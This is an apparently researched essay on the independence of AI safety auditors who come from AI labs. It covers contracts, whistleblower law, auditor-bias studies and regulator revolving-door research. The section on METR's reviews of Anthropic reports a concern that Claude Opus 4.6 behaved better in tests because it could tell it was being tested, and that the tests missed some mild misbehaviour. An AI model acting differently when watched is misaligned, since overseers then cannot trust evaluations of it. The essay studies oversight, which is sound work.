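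In an audit, a confidentiality agreement limits what a former employee can report much more than what they can help discover. Suppose a former employee remembers that the lab's monitoring software doesn't cover one research team. Telling the other auditors could break the agreement. Asking the lab for a list of every team and how each is monitored probably wouldn't, and an honest answer would reveal the gap. The finding would rest on a document that the whole audit team can see, which is better evidence than one person's memory. The approach fails if the lab's answer is false or incomplete, because the former employee would know it was wrong but might not be free to explain why.

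When the audited lab is the auditor's former employer, it can release the auditor from the duty of confidentiality for the audit, and an evaluator could make this a condition of taking the work. Auditing a competitor of the former employer is harder, because the secrets belong to a company that isn't involved and has no reason to give permission. Even a question such as "have you tried this?" could reveal a method. Labs do sue over trade secrets. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking them before a planned move to OpenAI.

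### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one that lasted for life and barred them from mentioning its existence. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they couldn't sell.

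An auditor bound by such terms could have praised OpenAI in public but not criticised it, and readers of the audit could not have known about the restriction. The auditor's chance of reporting a problem, which is part of the formula for audit quality, would have been close to zero.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the Vox report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause also bound the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. He wrote that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

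These promises address the worst of the problem, but they exclude mutual clauses, which matters to anyone hiring from OpenAI. Mutual clauses are most likely in individually negotiated exits, which tend to involve senior people. An evaluator should ask every recruit about such agreements before assigning any work.

The best-known person who refused to sign was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. *The New York Times* reported that he risked losing about $1.7 million in equity, most of what he owned. Someone prepared to lose that much is unlikely to soften a finding to protect $100,000. But OpenAI changed its policy and he didn't have to forfeit the equity, so a person can leave in protest and still own shares. Someone who left in protest can also be biased against the lab, and a lab that received a harsh report from a public critic would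 be sure to point this out.

### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete clause stops someone from joining a rival for a fixed time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce such clauses against employees. English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than necessary to protect the business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff, who stayed on the payroll during that period.

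Whether a non-compete applies to a former employee who joins an evaluator depends on the clause's wording. A typical non-compete covers work for competitors, and neither a nonprofit like METR nor the UK's AI Security Institute sells a rival model. A lab would also find it hard to persuade a court that it needed protection from a government tester. It would have a stronger case if the former employee joined a commercial firm that advises other labs as well as auditing them. No court appears to have ruled on how non-competes apply to AI evaluators.

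An employee on garden leave has resigned but remains employed by the lab, on full pay and away from the office, until the notice period ends, so he or she generally can't start any other job without permission, even with an employer that doesn't compete with the lab. Garden leave could therefore delay a move to the AI Security Institute even where a non-compete would not.

A year's delay would make former staff much less useful as auditors if their inside knowledge goes out of date as quickly as in the previous section's invented example. A lab could waive the wait for staff who join an evaluator, at little commercial cost.

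### When the law overrides these duties

US and UK law protect some disclosures by former employees, whatever their contracts say. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. A rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible securities violations. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. In the UK, a contract term is void if it would prevent a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects.

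California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on a product team may not be covered.

Most of these protections cover reports to the authorities, not to a private audit team. Most also require a suspected breach of the law, but much of what an auditor looks for is legal. For example, a lab that overstates its monitoring in a voluntary safety report may not have broken any law. A former employee who knows this could probably not rely on whistleblower law to tell the rest of the audit team, and would have to find another way to bring the evidence into the audit.

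## Do former insiders keep the loyalties and assumptions of the lab?

A former insider who has sold every share and got out of every agreement could still be a poor judge of the lab. Loyalty to former colleagues makes it unpleasant to write that a friend's work is inadequate. Someone who identifies with the lab still half thinks of it as "we" and may take criticism of the company personally. Other former insiders have no such feelings but agree with the lab about which risks matter and what counts as good evidence, so they may report everything they find and still miss whatever the lab missed.

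DeAngelo defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor both finds a problem and reports it. Loyalty and identification mainly reduce the chance of reporting it, while shared assumptions reduce the chance of finding it. Accounting researchers have run experiments on loyalty and identification. Shared assumptions are harder to study and probably harder to fix, because auditors can't declare assumptions they have never noticed.

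### Loyalty to former colleagues

In *The alumni effect and professional skepticism*, Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2018) tested how auditors treat a former colleague who now works for the client. They gave 140 managers at the four largest accounting firms the same draft accounts for a biotechnology company. Its chief financial officer wanted to leave the value of goodwill unchanged. Goodwill is the amount a company paid for another business beyond the fair value of what it bought, and estimating its current value takes a lot of judgment. The evidence suggested that the company might need to reduce that value, but it was inconclusive.

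The researchers varied only what they told the managers about the CFO. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are CFOs and Auditors Too Cozy?* (2018) reports the results.

| What the managers were told about the CFO | Share who agreed with the CFO |
|---|---|
| A partner at their own firm until two years ago, who had worked with them | 76% (35 of 46) |
| A former partner at another of the four firms | 48% (23 of 48) |
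| Nothing about earlier jobs | 39% |

The top two rows give the best estimate of the personal tie's effect, because both CFOs had the same professional standing. The gap between them is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 47 points because the groups are so small. The tie therefore probably mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Respect for expertise seems to have played a part too. Among managers who agreed with the CFO, those who knew the CFO had been a partner at either firm were more confident in their decision than those who knew nothing about the CFO's background.

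In the experiment, the auditor's colleague had moved to the client, whereas a former insider is the one who moved. The bond may be much the same, but a former insider usually has many friends at the lab and chose to leave them. The managers also only imagined their history with the CFO. A real friendship might sway an auditor more, although in a real audit someone would also check the work. The researchers deliberately made the evidence mixed, so the managers who agreed with the CFO were not necessarily wrong. The experiment is therefore most relevant to close calls, which are common in safety audits, such as whether a lab has tested a model thoroughly enough.

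Old ties can also make auditors more suspicious. Bhattacharjee and Brown (2018), in *The Impact of Management Alumni Affiliation and Persuasion Tactics*, varied whether a client's manager had once worked at the auditor's firm and whether the manager used a common persuasion tactic. Without the tactic, auditors identified more with a former colleague than with an equally experienced stranger, and the former colleague influenced them more. The tactic worked for strangers but backfired for former colleagues, because auditors more readily recognized it as inappropriate when a former colleague used it. In Jackson's *Alumni Affiliation* (2022), Brown explains that the auditor then "responds more punitively".

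Research described in Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* found that auditors with more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and that open pressure led to smaller corrections than subtle pressure did. But auditors pushed back when the pressure was so strong that they felt it compromised their professional independence. A lab that puts strong pressure on a former employee may therefore harm its own interests. The bigger danger for an audit is probably a friendly conversation, without any pressure, in which the auditor accepts an explanation they would have questioned from a stranger.

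Tiredness could make former insiders more likely to trust old colleagues too readily. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Earley, Kuselias and MacKenzie, 2024) examined how novice auditors collect evidence from a client's employee who used to work at their firm. The shared background led them to collect more evidence, perhaps because asking was easier. But when they were mentally depleted, they relied too much on the relationship and stopped collecting evidence too early. A former insider might likewise get more information from old colleagues early in an audit, but take their word for things when tired and close to a deadline. The effect may be weaker for the many former lab staff who are senior researchers, since the study's participants were beginners.

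### Identification with the lab

People can identify with an organisation without having friends there. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more strongly with a client were more likely to go along with its preferred accounting. Auditors with more experience, or a stronger attachment to their own profession, were less likely to go along. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found a similar pattern among 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms, and also linked identification to other lapses in audit quality.

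A survey can't show whether identifying with a client leads auditors to agree with it, because auditors who already agree with a client may come to identify with it. The auditors surveyed had also never worked for the client. Someone who spent five years at a lab may identify with it far more strongly than an accountant does with a client, or may have left because they no longer identified with it. The finding about experience is more worrying for AI audits, because a researcher who arrives from a lab may have ten years' experience of building models and none of telling a company that its evidence isn't good enough.

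Caring about a lab is different from identifying with it. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle define identification as a sense of oneness with the client that forms part of the auditor's self-image. They found that commitment to a client was separate from identification, and that it increased auditors' objectivity while identification reduced it. A former employee who badly wants the lab to be safe may for that reason be blunt about its failings.

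Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, tested identification with clients more directly, in two experiments where the auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who shared more of the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting. The effect disappeared when Bauer first reminded the auditors of their professional identity, which also made them more sceptical. Evaluators who have never worked at a lab could therefore identify with one whose stated values they admire, and a ban on hiring former employees would not prevent this.

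The results in Bauer's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, are less clear-cut. Auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree less with the client, even when reminded of that identity. When the right accounting answer was clear, the experiment was inconclusive about whether identification made a difference. It therefore can't confirm that identification matters less when the evidence is clear, although that would make sense.

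Reminding people of their professional identity takes little effort, and it may also work on those who belong to the organisation they are checking. *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* reports a laboratory experiment on internal auditors, who work for the company they examine. Strengthening their professional identity led those who identified strongly with their employer to rate weaknesses in its controls as more severe. Former insiders are more like these participants than Bauer's, because their attachment to the company came from working there.

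Reminding auditors of their profession is harder with AI auditors than with accountants. Accountants have exams, licences and a code of ethics that they can lose their livelihood for breaking, and AI auditors have no common equivalent. Some AI auditors think of themselves mainly as machine-learning researchers or as people working on AI safety, as do many of the lab staff they question. Reminding them of that identity could make them feel closer to the lab.

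### When auditors and labs share a blind spot

An auditor who feels no loyalty to a former lab may still share its assumptions about which risks are serious. If the lab worries mainly about models helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computers or sabotaging their developers, a former safety researcher may check its defences against all of these carefully but never ask how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Assumptions about how much evidence is enough can be just as easy to miss. If everyone at the lab accepts 200 clean test runs as sufficient, an auditor trained there may do the same without asking where the number came from.

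Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Someone could meet both conditions and still see risk exactly as Anthropic does. Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That should help them find problems, but people who learn about a system from its makers may also pick up the makers' assumptions.

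A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose two reviewers each have a probability *m* of missing a particular problem, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of problems and their errors are independent, both will miss *m*² of the problems. If their errors are correlated, the covariance is added to *m*². It measures how much more often they miss the same problem than they would if their errors were independent. For example, if each reviewer misses 30% of problems, both will miss 9% when their errors are independent (0.3²), but 19.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7).

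| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The main statistical argument for mixed teams is that the correlation between reviewers' errors can matter more than their skill. Suppose the first reviewer is a former insider who misses 30% of problems. Adding a second, equally skilled former insider whose errors have a 0.5 correlation with the first's would reduce the team's misses to 19.5%. An outsider whose errors were independent could miss as many as 65% of problems and the team would do just as well, because 0.3 × 0.65 is also 0.195.

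Adding more reviewers from the same background may not help either. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.5 if, for example, everyone from that background missed the same 18% or so of problems and each reviewer independently missed 15% of the rest. Five such reviewers together would still miss about 18% of problems. Five reviewers with fully independent errors would miss about 0.2%, even if each was individually no more accurate than the reviewers who share a background.

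Correlated errors also make a clean report less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious problem exists, and reviewers never raise false alarms. After one reviewer finds nothing, the probability of a problem falls to 23%. If a second reviewer also finds nothing, it falls to 8% when their errors are independent, but only to 16% when the correlation is 0.5. The same applies when the first reviewer is the lab's safety team and the second is an outside auditor who thinks as the team does.

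Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI auditors, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation could be close to zero for a simple question, such as whether a log exists, and much higher for a question about what future models might do. Two auditors who have never worked at a lab could also share a blind spot if they learned the field from the same papers.

### The common-community argument

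Some critics think that evaluators and lab safety teams are effectively one community. They read the same research, share worries about AI causing a catastrophe, get money from some of the same donors and meet socially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harshest version of this case, arguing that METR was never meaningfully independent. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The article doesn't document such a relationship between particular evaluators and the people they reviewed.

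Gyges also objects to METR's funding and staffing. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models. It recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving's main donor pipeline has provided 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grants, and notes that METR has deliberately spread its funding across other donors. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

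If the critics are right, excluding former lab staff would not solve the problem. Gyges points out that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving, which is not a lab. They could be as close to lab safety researchers as any former colleague, but a rule against hiring people who had worked at labs would not apply to them.

One reply is that shared concern about AI risk can make reviewers stricter. METR's stated mission starts from the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who take that seriously have a strong reason to look for flaws in a lab's safety case, while a reviewer who thinks the danger is science fiction might approve the same document with little scrutiny. The ratings organisation SaferAI is one example. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its main funder led an early investment in Anthropic and that an Anthropic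 researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

SaferAI has also consistently ranked Anthropic first among the companies it rates. Anthropic may deserve that, or the ratings may reward practices that both organizations consider important. The scores don't show which, because an evaluator who shares a lab's view of risk can be strict about the risks they both recognize and still miss others. The reply is therefore a good answer to the charge that evaluators are lenient, but a poor one to the charge that they share the labs' blind spots.

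Gyges makes a stronger case about personal ties than about shared beliefs. An evaluator can be deeply worried about AI and still not want to embarrass a housemate who works at the lab. Requiring evaluators to declare such ties, and keeping them off the affected audits, would be a small burden whatever one thinks of the community as a whole.

### Former insiders with a grievance

Some former insiders have the opposite bias. People who lost an argument, missed a promotion or stopped trusting the leadership can be eager to prove that the lab is reckless. Such auditors would readily report problems, so they would score highly on DeAngelo's formula, which doesn't account for false alarms.

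Suppose a lab makes 100 safety claims, of which 20 are flawed. A fair-minded auditor challenges 16 of the flawed claims and 4 of the sound ones, so 80% of the challenges are right. An auditor with a grudge challenges 18 of the flawed claims and 24 of the sound ones, so only 43% are right. The second auditor exposes two more problems, but the lab can answer the report by listing 24 mistakes in it.

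A grievance against a lab is still weak evidence that someone's criticism of it is wrong. People often fall out with an employer over something they saw, so an evaluator that rejected everyone who had left in anger would lose some of the best-informed candidates. People who leave a lab to audit labs are also unlikely to be typical of its staff, since those most content with its approach to safety have less reason to leave. Former insiders who become auditors could therefore judge the lab more harshly as a group than its current employees do, even if many still feel some loyalty to it.

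The same person can have both biases. A researcher who left because executives overruled the safety team may be unfair to the executives and too kind to the team. This could easily work in the lab's favour in an audit of a safety report, because the team will have written much of the report. It would therefore be more useful to ask whose work a recruit will be judging than whether the recruit is for or against the lab.

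### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments of its own models. If former insiders and their friends were always lenient, these reviews should be gentle, and the first one largely was. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence clearly presented and agreed that the risk of sabotage by the models was low. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then, but readers can't easily check whether METR also became more lenient during the exchange.

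The 2026 reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR thought the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell it was being tested. It also pointed to mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR still judged the report's support inadequate in an updated version of its review, *Review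 of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The autumn reviews followed the same pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called their review, which relied solely on the company's internal report, "relatively lightweight". In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

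These reviews are good evidence that the reviewers don't automatically go easy on Anthropic. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would hardly have published the mistake in the survey or questioned whether the company had missed its own warning line. The reviews are weaker evidence about METR's overall judgment, because each one criticises the argument and then accepts that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would write that if the models were safe and Anthropic had argued the case badly, but so might a reviewer who shared Anthropic's assumptions about what makes a model safe.

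METR's reasons for agreeing are consistent with both possibilities. In March it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use in which Opus 4.6 had caused no major incident. A lab would find that reassuring too, but a few weeks without an incident is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, a model would have a more than 99.9% chance of causing none in its first month.

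The reviews are also far from a controlled test of former insiders. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, so the October review offers little evidence of how people treat their own former employer. No team of outsiders reviewed the same documents with the same access, so there is nothing to compare METR's criticism with. The models also changed between reviews, and METR may have become harsher because the risks had grown or Anthropic's arguments had got worse.

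Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. It could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its checks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves whether the evidence justified METR's agreement, and have to decide how far to trust METR.

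## Are inspectors recruited from an industry softer on it?

Most of the accountants in those experiments and surveys had never worked for the client. Inspectors hired from the industry they oversee are a closer parallel to lab staff who become auditors. Researchers have looked for signs that such inspectors go easy on their old industry at the regulators of nursing homes, broadcasting, banking and accounting.

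Past employment in an industry could make inspectors more sympathetic to it or more skilled at inspecting it. A former nursing-home manager might excuse short staffing because she remembers how hard it was to find night staff. Or she might ask for last month's payroll because she knows that some homes bring in extra staff on inspection day. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) describes both views in the debate about bank regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. Some commentators blamed job moves for distorting regulators' actions in the banks' favour, while others saw them as a way for agencies to attract skilled people.

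Both predictions can be true of the same person, so a study could find no difference between former insiders and other inspectors because the two effects cancel out. The effect of past jobs is also hard to separate from that of future ones, since someone who came from an industry can easily go back to it. If such an inspector is lenient, the reason could be old loyalties or the hope of a job offer. A rule against hiring former insiders would not stop the industry from offering jobs to other inspectors.

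### Nursing homes and broadcasters

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and separated past employment in the industry from wanting a future job there. It divided softness into three attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and not being tough about enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past employment did not predict the other two attitudes, but wanting a future job in the industry did.

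Neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their job histories explained much of how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture (an overseer's drift towards the interests of the industry) depends more on the situation than on a person's history, and they called restrictions on hiring from the industry a flawed policy. That conclusion may not fully apply to AI. Nursing-home inspectors work to official standards, but AI auditors often have to decide what the standard should be, so their attitudes could matter more.

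Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. Suppose an evaluator starts with equal numbers of tough and soft auditors, and each year loses 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the soft ones. If it hires nobody new and no auditor becomes tougher or softer, 64% of those left after five years will be soft, a change the evaluator would miss if it tracked only whom it hires.

The evidence from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is older and less clear. In 1979 William Gormley studied commissioners who had come from broadcasting, and measured softness by decisions that favoured broadcasters. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) reports that he found such appointments made favourable decisions more likely. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen extended the work with decisions from 1955 to 1974, and looked at commissioners' jobs both before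 and after their time at the FCC.

Later papers disagree about what Cohen found. Emery and Faccio report that Cohen found industry background unimportant in explaining commissioners' votes. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) cites the same study as showing that commissioners from the industry supported it more throughout their careers as regulators. The FCC had only seven commissioners at a time in those years, so a few unusual people could have produced either result.

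Votes also can't reveal softness on subjects that never come to a vote. A 2020 study by Pawel Popiel, summarised by NewsLab, examined 7,530 FCC documents from 1994 to 2017 and found that industry ties affected which topics commissioners raised. It did not separate jobs held before joining the commission from those held after leaving it, so it can't show which mattered. The finding suggests looking at an auditor's choice of questions as well as the answers, because an auditor could be strict on every point in an audit and still have left the most awkward one out of its scope.

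### Bank supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan surveyed 254 people at the two Dutch financial supervisors, where about half the supervisory staff had come from the industry. On average, the respondents had worked in finance for 4.9 years before joining. The survey measured how strongly they identified with the financial sector, for example whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. Those who had worked in finance longer identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so past tenure accounted for about 3% of the variation.

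Respondents who identified more with the sector rated their own performance lower, once the analysis adjusted for how strongly they identified as supervisors. Without that adjustment, the correlation was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. An extra 6.4 years in finance was associated with stronger identification with the sector, and through it with performance only about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Past tenure had no significant direct effect. A strong professional identity offset even this small reduction, much as it did in Bauer's experiments with auditors.

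The survey measured how people thought their boss would rate their work, which is a poor guide to whether they went easy on a bank. It also left out hopes of future jobs. People who had been supervisors for longer identified with the financial sector no less than newcomers did, which may be the more useful result for AI auditors. A former insider's attachment to the industry may therefore not fade with time alone, although a single survey can't track how the same person changes over the years.

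*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), looked at enforcement rather than attitudes. It compared the career moves of US banking regulators with the number of enforcement actions in each state. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is lax. If banks want people who understand the rules, more should leave when enforcement is intense. The second explanation, which Lucca and colleagues called "regulatory schooling", fitted the data better.

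More people also joined the regulators when enforcement was intense. This counts against the idea that recruits from industry make an agency soft, but a wave of bank failures could have caused both the hiring and the enforcement. The study compared states and periods, not the decisions of former bankers with those of their colleagues, so it is better evidence about how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators than about how having held one does.

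The most relevant study for AI audits, *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026), separates an overseer's former employer from the rest of the industry. The researchers collected the CVs of 185 executives at 13 national bank supervisors from 2002 to 2019, almost 40% of whom had worked in finance. They then measured how banks' share prices moved when a supervisor announced a new executive, after removing general market movements. If investors expect softer treatment, a bank's shares should rise.

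| New executive | Announcements | Change on the day | Change over that day and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never worked in finance | 71 | −0.20% | −0.17% |
| Had worked in finance | 52 | −0.01% | +0.04% |
| Had worked for the bank itself | 19 | +0.49% | +0.85% |

Only the figures in the last row differ reliably from zero, and the one-day figure is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The 95% confidence interval for the two-day gain runs from about 0.2% to 1.5%. The gain had disappeared after five days, but that estimate is so imprecise that we can learn little from it about how long the effect lasted.

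Banks that competed with the new executive's former employer lost value around the announcement. Colonnello and colleagues think this points to favouritism, because a supervisor who was just better at the job would have little reason to help one bank at the expense of its rivals. They acknowledge that their method can't fully separate favouritism from expertise. Share prices also reflect how investors expected the supervisors to act, and those expectations may have been wrong.

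Reactions were more favourable when the new executive had worked in the industry within the past five years. This fits the idea that ties weaken with time, but seems to conflict with the Dutch survey. Both could be right if people lose their contacts at a former employer faster than they lose a general sense of belonging to the industry.

The researchers found no robust link between the share of former finance staff on a supervisor's board and its banks' later growth or capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. In Colonnello and colleagues' 2022 draft, banks under boards with more former finance staff had less capital and grew faster, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of lenient supervision. The 2026 version, which uses a slightly different sample, no longer supports that claim. This change is a good reason to be wary of any single result in this field, including the one about former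 employers.

The study can't rule out hopes of future jobs as an explanation, because 23 of the 41 executives with a finance background who had left their posts by 2019 went back to the industry for their next job. But only one returned to the same bank. So if investors expected favours for former employers in particular, the prospect of being rehired there is unlikely to be the reason.

Studies of the US Federal Reserve have found larger effects. Banks nominate a third of the directors of each regional Reserve Bank, and according to research cited in Colonnello and colleagues' draft, banks with a connected director gained from gentler supervision and better information. But many of these directors still run banks while they serve, so they are more like an auditor who still works at the lab than one who has left.

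### The US audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Its inspectors go through an auditor's files to judge whether the work supported the auditor's conclusion, which is close to what METR does with a lab's safety report. Most people who know how to audit a big company trained at the large audit firms, so the PCAOB has recruited many of its inspectors from the firms it inspects.

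The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thinks this has made the regulator weak. POGO's *Captured* points out that the law that created the PCAOB reserved two of the five board seats for accountants, though it also capped their number at two. POGO counted only 18 enforcement actions in 16 years against the US arms of the four largest firms or their employees, even though PCAOB inspectors had repeatedly reported faulty audits by those firms. POGO's director concluded that the board needed "greater independence from the industry".

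These figures don't show that inspectors from the firms were soft, because the inspectors found the faulty audits and others decided whether to punish the firms. Loyola University Chicago's *U.S. Auditing Watchdog’s Inspections Program Needs Work* describes a later study of the inspection programme, carried out by more than two dozen former inspectors. They complained of inadequate training and of public reports that the PCAOB had sanitised. Former inspectors have an interest in blaming the regulator, but if they are right, inspectors from the firms did find problems and the regulator then weakened their findings. An AI evaluator could also weaken a former insider's findings, for example to keep its access to a lab.

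Defenders of hiring from the firms argue that nobody else can do the job well. A 2026 complaint from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, indirectly supports them. Cato objected that the PCAOB staff who write auditing standards largely lack recent experience auditing public companies, and called the resulting standards "disconnected from reality". POGO and Cato could both be right, since writing workable rules and punishing firms that break them are different tasks.

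The choice of leader may matter as much as the inspectors' backgrounds. Fortune (2024) described Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, as a relative outsider to the industry. Penalties rose during her term, even though many of the inspectors were probably the same people as before. The new chair, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Awaits Latest Shake-Up With New Slate of Leaders*, is a retired audit partner from EY, one of the four largest firms. Neither appointment isolates the effect of a chair's background, because a chair's politics and priorities also affect penalties.

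The PCAOB's worst known scandal involved people who moved the other way, from the board to the industry. According to Fortune, the SEC found in 2018 that former PCAOB staff had passed secret details of the board's inspections to the audit firm KPMG. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* reports that researchers found 104 people who went from inspection work to senior jobs at large audit firms. An inspector who once worked at a firm may therefore also be thinking about a future job there.

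### Why the effect is hard to measure

Regulators don't hire at random. Bankers who become supervisors, like people who leave a lab to audit labs, may be stricter than those who stay. Someone whose career in the industry had stalled might be more eager to please it. Managers also choose who inspects which company. If they send former insiders to the most complicated companies, those inspectors will report more problems than their colleagues even if they are more lenient.

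It is also hard to tell strict inspectors from bad companies, because the rate of published problems depends on how common the problems are as well as on the two terms in DeAngelo's formula. If 40% of audits are faulty and inspectors find and publish three-quarters of the faults, the published rate is 30%. If that rate drops to 15% the next year, the share of faulty audits may have fallen to 20%, or inspectors may have found or published half as large a share of the faults.

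The PCAOB's findings against the four largest audit firms fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the audits got better or the inspections got easier. Inspection reports are among the few objective measures of audit firms' performance, so there is little else to check them against. AI auditing has even less to check against, because nobody knows how many serious problems a lab's safety report contains.

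Detecting a small difference between former insiders and outsiders takes a lot of data. Suppose outsiders report a problem in 50% of inspections and former insiders in 45%. A study would need roughly 1,600 inspections by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A smaller study could easily find no significant difference even if former insiders are softer. The weak results for Dutch supervisors and European banks are compatible with a modest bias or with none.

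Overseers usually keep recruits from inspecting a recent employer, so most studies measure how inspectors treat an industry in general, or companies where they never worked. This is a serious gap for AI audits, because a former insider would often be most useful at the lab they know best. The rules that kept inspectors away from their old colleagues may partly explain the low levels of bias in these studies, so the studies don't show that such rules are unnecessary.

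### The audited lab and its competitors

The European bank study is the clearest warning about auditors who once worked at the lab they audit. A background in finance made no clear difference to investors, but a past job at the bank itself did. The warning is mostly about whether an auditor appears independent, since it is based on investors' expectations of favouritism. Readers of a safety audit may well expect the same from a lab's former employee.

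Two details strengthen the warning for many lab recruits. Investors reacted more to executives who had worked in the industry within the last five years, and most people who have left a frontier lab did so more recently than that. In the nursing-home study, former senior managers were the ones with less tough attitudes. Several of the best-known former insiders at AI evaluators led teams at a lab, so they are more like those managers than like a former care assistant. Both details provide little evidence about how an engineer two levels below a team leader would behave.

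The evidence that overseers are soft on the industry they came from is weak. Overseers' past work in banking in general did not move share prices, and past work in nursing homes explained little about actual enforcement. An evaluator would therefore have little reason to exclude a former OpenAI researcher from an audit of Anthropic just for having worked at a lab. The fall in competing banks' share prices suggests a different worry, that overseers will treat their old employer's rivals worse than the old employer.

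That worry matters more in AI because there are so few labs. A bank supervisor may come from one of many banks, but an organisation that audits all the frontier labs will eventually audit most of its recruits' former employers. Ranking the labs is the most awkward case, because a former OpenAI employee who marks Anthropic down slightly also helps OpenAI, even without working on OpenAI's own score.

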